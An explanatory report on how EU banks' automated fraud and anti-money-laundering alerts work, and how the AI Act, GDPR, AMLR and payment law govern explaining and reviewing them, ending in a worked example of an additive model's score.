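# Explaining automated fraud and anti-money-laundering alerts under EU financial regulation

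## How a payment or customer is flagged, and who needs to know why

Banks and payment firms in the European Union check the payments they process and the accounts they hold for signs of fraud and money laundering. Fraud is deception for gain, such as buying something with stolen card details, and money laundering is making criminal proceeds look legitimate. This checking is usually called transaction monitoring, and large banks automate most of it. When a monitoring system finds something unusual, it produces an alert, which is a notice to review a payment, account or customer rather than a finding of wrongdoing.

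Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion a year earlier, according to figures published by the EU's banking authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). This was only about 0.002% of the value of all transactions.

EU law requires banks, payment firms and certain other businesses, known as obliged entities, to look for money laundering and take measures against it. An obliged entity that suspects laundering or terrorist financing must send a suspicion report to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which analyses such reports and passes some to law enforcement. A tipping-off ban forbids the entity to tell customers that it has made, or may make, a report. A customer may therefore lose an account without learning the full reason, while the bank's staff, its supervisor and perhaps a judge are entitled to know more.

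### One alert, from data to outcome

Suppose a shop owner pays €9,500 in cash into a business account four times within two weeks. Software first condenses the records of these deposits into features, which are numbers or categories that describe behaviour. These might include the total cash deposited over 14 days (€38,000) and the share of round amounts. Some features suggest lower risk. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper of August 2026 that draws on banks' experience with machine-learning models, gives payments to government agencies as an example.

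A rule or a model then processes the features. A rule either fires or does not. A model usually gives a score, and the bank sets a threshold above which a score becomes an alert. The threshold is partly a business decision, since it depends on how much missed crime the bank will tolerate, what its supervisor expects and how many alerts its staff can read. If the bank hires more analysts and lowers the threshold, customers whose behaviour has not changed will start to generate alerts.

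Not every alert reaches a person. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) draws on 23 interviews from 2020 and 2021 to describe a European bank that was testing a model for triage, the filtering and ranking of alerts. The bank ran transactions through 70 to 100 rule-based scenarios. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then gave alerts from the simpler scenarios a risk score from 1 to 100. The bank tried two uses for the score. In one, the system automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts and a dedicated team checked the closures, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, planners used the score only to decide which alerts investigators should take first.

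An investigator who opens the shop owner's alert will look beyond the features, at what the shop sells, where its owner lives and whether the deposits fit the season. Investigators close many alerts at this stage with a written comment. If doubt remains, a case team takes over. It may combine several alerts into one case, and it either closes the case or files a suspicion report. The bank may also monitor the customer more closely or end the relationship. According to the Dutch Banking Association, analysts at Dutch banks currently decide whether to report, even when a model raised the alert.

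### How fraud monitoring differs from anti-money-laundering monitoring

Fraud monitoring often has to finish before the payment does. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-fraud model at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day. The system has 200 milliseconds per transaction to compute 87 features, score the payment and generate any explanation. The features cover the payment amount, the type of merchant, the distance from the cardholder's home region, the device, and recent spending compared with the cardholder's own history. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system either blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst, depending on the amount and on how clear-cut the score is. A block can therefore take effect before anyone has seen the case. The bank usually learns later whether the system was right, because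 cardholders dispute payments they did not make.

Anti-money-laundering monitoring mostly happens after the payment. Dutch banks work this way, and the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) reports that most payment firms do too. The association is a trade body, and it was arguing to AMLA, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, against any general duty to monitor payments before execution. Its complaint that earlier checks would delay legitimate payments may therefore reflect its members' interests. Its other argument, that some risks only become visible in a series of payments, is harder to dispute. For example, the shop owner's deposits do not form much of a pattern until the third or fourth has arrived.

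Fraud and money-laundering detection also differ in what a bank finds out afterwards. Gerlings and Constantiou note that banks rarely learn the outcome of their suspicion reports, and that official investigations can take months. This matters because many models learn from labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases. For card fraud, the label is whether the bank later confirmed the fraud. For money laundering, banks use substitutes such as whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank filed a report, or whether it dropped the customer. The Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that none of these is a gold standard, and that a more drastic outcome is not necessarily a more accurate label.

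A model trained on such labels learns to recognise what earlier analysts found suspicious. It will tend to miss the same kinds of laundering they did, because undetected cases are recorded in the data as normal behaviour. An explanation of the model's score can show that a customer resembles people the bank suspected before, but not that the customer is laundering money.

### Rules, supervised models and anomaly detection

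Rules are the traditional method, and they have the great advantage that the rule is also the reason for the alert. The Dutch Banking Association gives the example of a rule that produces an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. All four of the shop owner's deposits would fall below that threshold. Splitting deposits in this way is a well-known typology, or pattern of laundering, and a bank can write another rule that counts deposits over a period. That may be enough for a pattern this simple. Schemes such as VAT carousel fraud are harder to detect because they produce many signs that mean little separately. Rules broad enough to catch these schemes also flag a good deal of ordinary trade.

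Supervised models learn from labelled cases which combinations of features were associated with a bad outcome. They range from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. Such a model can learn that split cash deposits followed by transfers to a high-risk country are a stronger warning sign than either behaviour alone. A bank may train one general model for all its risks, or a set of smaller "focus" models that each cover one typology. Focus models make an alert easier to explain because the analyst can see which model produced the high score. The bank can also set a separate threshold for each. But because focus models are trained separately, they tend to miss risks that interact.

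Unsupervised models need no labels. Clustering groups customers who behave alike, and anomaly detection picks out those who differ most from a reference group. An isolation forest, for instance, repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if it ends up alone after only a few splits. These methods can detect forms of laundering that nobody has yet described. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and the Dutch Banking Association reports that unsupervised models generally produce more false positives than supervised ones. The reason for an alert also becomes a comparison with other customers, so it is only as good as the choice of comparison group. For example, a florist's rise in sales each February, for Valentine's Day, would look unusual in a group of dentists.

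Banks combine these methods. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One of the banks used a supervised model to filter the alerts from its rules, another supervised model to score customers for suspicion, and an anomaly detector. In a set-up like this, there may be more than one explanation for why a customer was flagged. Closing the alert needs a separate explanation, and a different model may have made that decision.

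### Why so many alerts are false

Even a good detector produces many false alerts when its target is rare. The card-fraud system that Mestre and colleagues describe handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which the bank eventually confirms about 0.08%, or 3,360, as fraudulent. For illustration, if a system detected 80% of these frauds and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 4,196,640 honest payments, it would catch 2,688 frauds, miss 672, and produce about 4,197 false alerts. About 39% of its 6,885 alerts would be correct.

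The share of alerts that are right is the system's precision, and the share of frauds that it catches is its recall. If *p* is the fraudulent share of payments, *r* the recall and *f* the share of honest payments flagged, then

precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* falls, the number of true alerts falls, but the number of false alerts barely changes. In the table, only the prevalence of fraud varies, while the 80% and the 0.1% stay fixed.

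| Fraudulent share of payments | Frauds per day | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 3,360 | 2,688 | 4,197 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 420 | 336 | 4,200 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 42 | 34 | 4,200 | 0.8% |

The middle row is realistic, since fraud made up around 0.01% of card payments by number in Cyprus in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The European figure of 0.002% can't be used in this calculation because it is a share of value. At these detection rates, an alert is more likely to be right than wrong only if fraud exceeds about 0.125% of payments.

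Real systems can do better than the example. The model that Mestre and colleagues describe reached a precision of 71% and a recall of 83% on test data. If the test data contained the same share of fraud as live traffic, the model wrongly flagged only about 0.03% of honest payments. Overall accuracy is close to useless here because a system that never flagged anything would classify 99.92% of payments correctly, more than the 99.88% that the system in the worked example achieves.

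The proportions are worse in anti-money-laundering work. Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that 95–98% of alerts from rule-based systems are false positives, that around 5% of investigations lead to a suspicion report, and that law enforcement investigates about one report in ten. By those figures, a thousand alerts lead to about 50 reports and five law enforcement investigations. The estimates are rough and predate much of the move to machine learning. The label "false" is also less certain than in card fraud, because it means that the bank found an innocent explanation, which may be wrong.

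Customers flagged by an alert are often innocent, so an explanation can be entirely correct about the model and still mislead an analyst about the customer.

### Who asks why

Five audiences may ask for the reason behind an alert, and they need different things from the answer.

| Audience | Question |
|---|---|
| Analyst | What in this behaviour should I look at, and does it have an ordinary explanation? |
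| Model owner | Does the system catch the risks we built it for, and what does it miss? |
| Supervisor | Can the firm show how its monitoring works, and account for this particular alert? |
| Customer | Why did you stop my payment or close my account, and what can I do about it? |
| Court | Did the firm have lawful grounds for what it did, and can the other side test them? |

Analysts need information they can act on. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, investigators could see whether the model rated an alert as low, medium or high risk, but not why. One of them admitted that the rating strongly influenced how they treated an alert. A planner worried that colleagues would waste time puzzling over high scores. The bank's developers had accuracy figures, error curves and plenty of other information about the model, but one of them doubted that any of it would help an investigator.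 It does help a model owner, who needs to know how the system performs over thousands of cases.

Kuiper and colleagues listed ten types of information that could support an explanation, from the reasons for a single outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. The supervisors considered all ten relevant to anti-money-laundering models, so they may ask a bank for any of them. Of the two banks that answered, one largely agreed, while the other thought supervisors needed only four, which did not include the reasons for a particular outcome. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors take a wider view of explanation than banks do. With so few institutions, it may be safer to conclude that banks disagree about what supervisors need.

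Secrecy becomes an issue when explanations go to customers and courts, who are outside the firm, because banks fear that a detailed account of their detection methods would help criminals avoid them. The Dutch Banking Association reads a Dutch case involving the online bank bunq as confirming that anti-money-laundering duties can outweigh an individual's request for a detailed explanation of a model, but says the case law is still developing.

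What each audience can demand depends mainly on these EU instruments:

- The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR) obliges firms to monitor customers and report suspicions, and applies from 10 July 2027; national laws govern until then.
- AMLA's guidelines under Article 26(5) of the AMLR deal with how firms should monitor, and appeared in final form on 2 December 2026, as Abbott Pugh reported in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (2026).
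- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, including people's access to it and decisions that machines make about them.
- The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers payment security and disputes over payments.
- The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and does not currently class anti-money-laundering systems as high-risk.

### Explaining a model, explaining an output and justifying a decision

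There are at least two kinds of explanation. A global explanation describes which features a model uses and which matter most across all customers. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the shop owner's score. The Dutch Banking Association illustrates the local kind with an invented alert that scores 0.97. Total cash paid in over three months contributes 80% of the score, round amounts 15% and cash withdrawals 3%. Banks often compute such shares with SHAP, a method based on game theory. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other, because cash may matter little across the whole customer base and still account for nearly all of one shop owner's score.

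Unlike an explanation, a justification gives grounds for what the bank did, and those grounds must include facts about the customer and a legal or policy standard as well as facts about the model. An explanation that cash deposits contributed 80% of a score does not show that the deposits were suspicious. If the shop sells Christmas trees and the deposits arrived in December, the explanation is still accurate, but the case for a suspicion report is weak. Conversely, an analyst who finds invoices that do not match the deposits may have good grounds to report, even if the model produced the alert for a poor reason.

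Records that keep only the model's output cause problems later. At the bank Gerlings and Constantiou studied, investigators who closed an alert wrote a comment describing the outcome. When the model closed one, the file held only a risk score, which was not enough for auditors or for case investigators who later had to reopen the alert as part of a larger case. One of the bank's data scientists doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model had closed some alerts and left others open.

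## Working out which EU rules apply to an alert

An alert on its own changes little for the customer, and EU law attaches few duties to it. Most duties to explain or review depend on what the firm does next, such as declining a payment, closing an account or refusing a loan, so the same model can fall under different rules in different cases. The practical way to find the applicable rules is to identify the consequence for the customer first and then examine the software.

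For any alert, a firm can go through these steps:

1. Record what happened to the customer, on what date, and who or what decided it.
2. If the alert helped to decide whether someone gets credit, check the high-risk rules in the AI Act.
3. If software in effect took a decision with serious consequences for a person, check Article 22 of the GDPR.
4. If the firm acted to prevent money laundering, check Article 76(5) of the AMLR, which applies from 10 July 2027.
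5. If the firm refused a payment or blocked a card, check payment law.

Several of these may apply to the same alert, so the whole list is worth checking even after a match. The date matters because some of the rules are already law but do not yet apply.

### Does the AI Act treat monitoring as high-risk?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Software that is not part of a regulated product is high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists use cases in eight areas. The most important entry for banks is point 5(b), which covers AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that credit scores determine access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that scoring may repeat historical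 patterns of discrimination. It adds that fraud-detection systems provided for by Union law should not count as high-risk.

The wording of point 5(b) does not support the claim, often made on compliance websites, that anti-money-laundering systems are high-risk. A laundering score estimates how closely a customer's behaviour resembles known or suspected crime, whereas creditworthiness concerns a person's ability and willingness to repay. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, also place anti-money-laundering systems outside point 5(b) unless their intended use includes assessing creditworthiness. The Commission treats the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so nobody can add a use case by analogy.

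The Commission does not reach this answer through the fraud exception, reasoning that other EU legislation governs anti-money-laundering work and that such work does not concern financial fraud. The distinction matters when a bank uses one output for several purposes. A fraud detector stays outside point 5(b) even if a lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness, as long as detecting fraud is its main intended use. An anti-money-laundering model does not have this exception, and may become high-risk if it is functionally linked to credit scoring and also intended for that purpose.

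Monitoring systems are not high-risk under Annex III merely because they can affect access to an essential service. Point 5(b) applies only where a system assesses creditworthiness or produces a credit score. The more serious argument for the high-risk label is based on harm to customers. The Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among essential private services, and a customer can lose both because of a money-laundering alert. That harm may be a good reason for the Commission to extend the list, which it can do by delegated act.

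Another argument for high-risk classification is that banks look for crime and report it to the state, which could bring their systems under point 6 of Annex III. That point covers certain systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. However, the Commission explains "on behalf of" as covering private bodies to which a public authority has outsourced its activities, and a bank monitors customers under its own legal duty. The argument is also weakened by recital 59, under which systems intended for FIUs' administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. It would be odd to classify a bank's system more strictly than that of the FIU that analyses its reports.

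The law firm William Fry reads the draft guidelines in the same way. A European Parliament resolution on AI in the financial sector identified only two high-risk use cases for finance, in point 5(b) of Annex III and in point 5(c), which concerns life and health insurance. None of this binds a court. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will remain non-binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. A bank would therefore do well to base its classification on the text of Annex III and cite the draft only as support.

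The file should describe the system's intended purpose precisely, because the classification depends on it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a credit-scoring system out of Annex III. Splitting it into modules does not either, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as credit scoring normally does. A fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above €10,000 is probably not an AI system, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

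The Act can still apply to a model that is not high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A model that flagged customers for their nationality and age alone would be hard to defend under this provision, while one that flags split cash deposits is easier to defend, particularly if an analyst then checks where the money came from.

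### When the AI Act's rules start to apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the first harmonised standard appeared only that month.

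The start date of Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation, is less clear. The right belongs to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer, here the bank, bases on output from a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

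The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right it grants has applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in the postponed part. Under a transitional rule in Article 111, as amended in July 2026, the Act applies to high-risk systems put into service before the new date in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this keeps every credit model in use today outside Article 86 until then, and those whose design has not changed significantly stay outside it afterwards. Courts have had little opportunity to settle the point, and a customer could argue that this reading defeats the purpose of the right.

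Article 86 would add little for monitoring alerts in any case. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for the right, wants explanations that enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. A customer whose bank closes their account after a laundering alert is more likely to get such an explanation under the AMLR than under Article 86.

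### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decision-making when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Firms have often argued that a score falls outside Article 22 because it only informs a decision that somebody else takes.

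The Court of Justice rejected a version of this argument in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

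The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on a broad meaning of "decision" and on recital 71, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would often be unable to give one because it did not know how the score worked.

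A fraud score that a lender buys from an outside company fits this reasoning closely. If the lender turns down nearly everyone above a certain score, the company that calculates it may be taking the decision. The position is less certain when one bank both runs the model and decides, because the bank can explain both steps and the gap that worried the Court does not arise. Even if SCHUFA is limited to scores passed between organisations, as a bank could argue, the bank's final decision would still be automated in substance if its analysts routinely approve whatever the model recommends. Gerlings and Constantiou's investigator, who admitted to being strongly influenced by a risk rating, is a harder case because influence alone does not show that the rating decided the outcome.

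The effect on the person must also be serious. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, this depends on whether the decision significantly affects someone's circumstances or choices, has a lasting effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Losing a bank account will usually qualify, while a shop payment that succeeds on the second attempt probably will not. Many cases fall in between, such as a card that stops working for three days while its owner is abroad.

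If Article 22 applies, the firm needs one of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, Union or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The Court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a firm needs a ground even if nobody complains. When it relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The contract ground seems plausible for the card-fraud system described by Mestre and colleagues, which has 200 milliseconds to deal with each payment, but it is much weaker for an account closure that could wait a day for an analyst.

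Recital 71 mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which law may authorise automated decisions. A recital can't authorise anything by itself, though firms sometimes treat this one as a general permission. The firm needs a legal provision that permits the decision and protects the person affected. A legal duty to monitor payments does not obviously include permission to make every resulting decision without human involvement.

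The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a Digital Omnibus on data rules that is separate from the one on AI. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would weaken the objection that the account closure could have waited for an analyst. The current text still applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the change and it starts to apply.

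Article 22 of the GDPR protects people rather than companies. If the shop owner with the four cash deposits trades under her own name, she can rely on it. A limited company generally can't, even if she is its only shareholder. The GDPR still applies to the bank's processing of her own personal data.

### What the AMLR adds for laundering decisions

In the AMLR, paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) permits obliged entities to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or from processes involving AI, subject to three conditions. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the paragraph also applies to decisions that are not solely automated, such as one that results from a process involving AI but is signed by an analyst. It covers simple automated rules too, so replacing a machine-learning model with a list of thresholds would not avoid the conditions.

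The first condition is that the system may only process data the firm obtained under Chapter III of the AMLR, which covers customer due diligence, the checks a firm makes on who its customers are and what they do. Due diligence includes ongoing monitoring, so a customer's transactions should qualify, but browsing data from the bank's marketing department would not. The condition may be harder to apply when a bank detects fraud and laundering on the same platform. To prevent card fraud, for example, the platform might record which phone a customer uses. A laundering model could use that record only if the bank also obtained it as part of due diligence, and the paragraph gives no test for data collected for two purposes.

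The second condition is meaningful human intervention to ensure that a decision is accurate and appropriate. It applies to decisions:

- to enter into or maintain a business relationship with a customer, or to refuse to do so;
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside any business relationship;
- to increase or decrease the extent of the due diligence measures applied to a customer.

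This list does not include raising, ranking or closing an alert, stopping a payment by an existing account holder, or filing a suspicion report. A bank may therefore let software generate alerts without an analyst approving each one. For the listed decisions, whether intervention is meaningful depends on the reviewer's information, time, competence and authority. AMLA's monitoring guidelines are relevant to how a firm arranges that intervention.

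The item on due diligence can cover automatic changes to a customer's risk rating, because many banks check customers with higher ratings more closely. If an alert automatically moves the shop owner from medium to high risk, and the bank then demands more documents and reviews her account more often, the software has increased the extent of her due diligence. The bank needs a human in that step even though it has not restricted her account. The same applies when software reduces the checks on a customer it rates as low risk. It is less clear whether a single request for an invoice while an analyst investigates an alert counts as an increase or as ordinary monitoring.

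The third condition is that the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. The wording does not limit this condition to the three listed types of decision. A customer might therefore be entitled to an explanation when an anti-money-laundering system stops a payment, even though the law did not require a human to review it. An internal alert that leads to no action fits less easily within the paragraph, because it is doubtful that the bank has made any decision about the customer.

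The right to an explanation and to challenge a decision has an exception for anything "in relation to" a suspicion report. On a narrow reading, the exception would cover only the decision to report, so the customer could still ask why the bank closed the account, provided the answer did not reveal a report. On a wider reading, it would also cover an account closure based on the same suspicion. The tipping-off ban gives banks a reason to prefer the wider reading, but that reading would leave customers without an explanation in many of the cases where they most need one. Under either reading, banks would still have to decide how much they can explain without revealing a report.

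*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) gives reasons to doubt whether rules tied to individual decisions protect people well enough. It argues that AI has turned suspicion from a judgement about a particular event into a continuous process, in which scores change as new data arrive. By the time a person reviews the case, the system may already have shaped the conclusion. This is a fair criticism of Article 76(5), which requires no human involvement in the many automated steps before a listed decision. However, requiring human involvement for every alert would be expensive, and rushed reviewers would probably provide little protection. It may be better to test the alerting system as a whole and reserve careful individual review for decisions that affect the customer.

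Until Article 76(5) applies, firms follow national laws based on earlier directives. The AMLR, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), criticises their fragmented approach in its recitals. The GDPR already applies throughout the EU, so a bank that closes accounts automatically cannot wait for the AMLR before considering human review.

### What payment law requires

Payment law contains a separate duty to monitor for fraud. Article 2 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which supplements PSD2, requires payment service providers to have mechanisms that detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments. These must take account of how the customer normally behaves when using their security credentials. They must consider at least the following:

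- lists of compromised or stolen authentication elements, such as passwords;
- the amount of each payment;
- known fraud scenarios;
- signs of malware during authentication;
- unusual use of a device or software that the provider supplied to the customer.

The regulation does not require machine learning, and a provider could meet this minimum with a rule-based system. It does not give the customer a right to see the resulting score. Its documentation and audit requirements apply to the provider's security measures as a whole.

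A low fraud score can also exempt a payment from strong customer authentication. Providers must normally use this for electronic payments, checking at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. Article 18 allows the exemption for remote payments that real-time analysis identifies as low-risk, as long as the provider's overall fraud rate is low enough. The limit is 0.13% for remote card payments of up to €100 and 0.01% for those of up to €500. A provider that uses the exemption must have its method, model and reported fraud rates audited at least once a year. An alert may therefore do no more than make the customer confirm a purchase on their phone, a minor inconvenience that is unlikely to come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

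If a provider refuses a payment order, Article 79 of PSD2 requires it to notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. Article 68 similarly requires a provider to give reasons when it blocks a card on suspicion of fraud. Both articles make an exception where other law prohibits disclosure, and Article 68 also exempts information that would compromise security. These duties apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the customer may be able to get reasons even where the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

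A new Payment Services Regulation is meant to replace much of PSD2. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but its duties will begin only after formal adoption, publication and a transition period. The Commission's original 2023 proposal would move the monitoring duty into the regulation itself, specify the data that providers may process for it, and let providers share the account identifiers of suspected fraudsters. PSD2 and the delegated regulation still apply to alerts raised in 2026.

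### Four alerts, sorted by consequence

The table applies the procedure to four common outcomes. In each case, the customer is assumed to be a person rather than a company, and a machine-learning model is assumed to have raised or scored the alert. The AMLR column describes the position once that regulation applies.

| Outcome | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | AMLR Article 76(5) | Payment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
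| A fraud model stops a card payment in real time | Not high-risk | Applies only if the effect on the customer is serious | Does not apply to a decision made only to prevent payment fraud | Monitoring duty; notice of refusal, with reasons if possible |
| A bank closes an account after a laundering alert | Not high-risk, unless the model also serves credit scoring | Applies if the software in effect decided | Human intervention; explanation and challenge, except in relation to a suspicion report | Rules on ending a payment account contract |
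| A lender refuses a loan on a fraud score | Fraud model not high-risk; a credit model that uses its output is | Likely to apply if the refusal is automatic or draws strongly on the score | Does not apply to a decision made only to prevent loan fraud | Generally none |
| Software closes an alert without human review | Not high-risk | Unlikely to apply | Not a listed decision, unless it also reduces due diligence | Depends on whether a fraudulent payment went through |

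The answer for the card payment changes if the bank stopped it on suspicion of laundering. Article 71 of the AMLR will generally require firms to hold back a transaction they suspect until they have reported it, and the tipping-off ban will limit what they can tell the customer. The payment is not an occasional transaction because the cardholder already has a relationship with the bank, so Article 76(5) does not require human intervention. A bank should record which system stopped a payment and for what purpose, because an entry such as "blocked: high risk" does not show which law applies.

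For the account closure, the most important record is what the analyst did between the alert and the letter to the customer. If the analyst examined the shop owner's invoices and decided that they did not match her deposits, the bank has good evidence that a person made the decision. If the analyst opened the file for 20 seconds and clicked "approve", the bank may already have breached Article 22, and from July 2027 it would also have trouble showing meaningful intervention. The date of the closure determines whether the AMLR condition applies, even if the alert came months earlier.

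The rules that apply to the loan refusal depend on how the lender used the fraud score. If the lender rejected the application outright because software detected a forged payslip, this is fraud detection, so Article 86 of the AI Act would not apply. The applicant could still rely on the GDPR if nobody reviewed the rejection. If the fraud score was one input to a credit model, the credit model is the high-risk system, and Article 86 could eventually entitle the applicant to an explanation of the model's role in the decision. The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to an explanation and human review when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

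A lender has particular reason to be careful with a laundering score, because Article 76(4) of the AMLR will prohibit processing personal data on the basis of that regulation for commercial purposes. Refusing a customer because of suspected laundering may be legitimate, but using the same score to predict default or set an interest rate would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

An automatically closed alert usually gives the customer nothing to challenge. If it was a laundering alert, the main risk is that the bank has missed something it should have reported, and the supervisor is more likely than the customer to ask why. If it was a fraud alert, the customer may be the victim, and PSD2 generally requires the provider to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, whatever its model's output. A closure can also affect later decisions, for example if the system treats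 it as evidence of innocence and lowers the customer's risk rating. When the lower rating leads to lighter due diligence, Article 76(5) will require human intervention in that change, even though it does not require any in closing the alert.

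## Choosing between an interpretable model and a separate explanation

None of the rules in the previous section prescribes a type of model. A bank can choose an interpretable model, which people can read directly to see why it produced an output, or a more complex model with a separate method that explains the output afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). For single card payments, the available tests suggest that a well-chosen interpretable model loses little or no accuracy. For laundering that runs through many accounts, complex models may have a real advantage, but most of the evidence comes from synthetic data.

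### Models that contain their own reasons

When a single rule triggers an alert, the reason is the condition the customer met, such as making four cash deposits of between €9,000 and €10,000 within two weeks. But the thresholds are fixed, so the rule would miss deposits of €8,900. The Dutch Banking Association advises banks to test whether a rule is enough even for simple risks like this one, because a machine-learning model may perform better.

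A scorecard gives points for each feature and adds them up. Logistic regression does the same, but an algorithm fits the weights to past cases and the total is converted into a probability. An alert is explained by listing the largest contributions to the total, each of which is a feature's value multiplied by its weight. Because the weight is fixed, every extra €1,000 in cash adds the same amount to the total, although the step from €9,000 to €10,000 may matter far more than the step from €90,000 to €91,000. Combinations of features count only if someone adds them by hand.

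Decision trees sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, while rule lists apply if-then rules in order until one matches. In a tree, the reason for an alert is the path the case followed, for example "more than €30,000 in cash, at least three deposits, account less than a year old". A tree five levels deep can have 32 end points, but no path has more than five conditions. Short trees are easy to read, but they divide customers crudely, and a small change in the training data can produce quite a different tree.

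### Reading one alert from an additive model

Generalised additive models keep the simple addition of logistic regression but replace each weight with a curve. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern version from Microsoft Research, also includes some pairs of features:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 for a suspicious case and 0 for any other, so E[*y*] is the probability *p* that the case is suspicious. The function *g* converts *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The term β₀ is the starting value, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two features.

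*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how an EBM learns these curves. The algorithm fits a shallow tree to the remaining errors using one feature at a time, and cycles through all the features many times. It repeats this on different samples of the data and averages the results. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and it scores a case by looking up one value per term and adding them.

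The table shows how this might work for the shop owner who deposited €9,500 four times. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Her value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −6.0 |
| Cash deposited in 14 days | €38,000 | +2.4 |
| Deposits between €9,000 and €10,000 | 4 | +1.9 |
| Share of round amounts | 100% | +0.5 |
| Years as a customer | 8 | −0.7 |
| Cash total combined with type of business | €38,000, retail | −0.6 |
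| Total | – | −2.5 |

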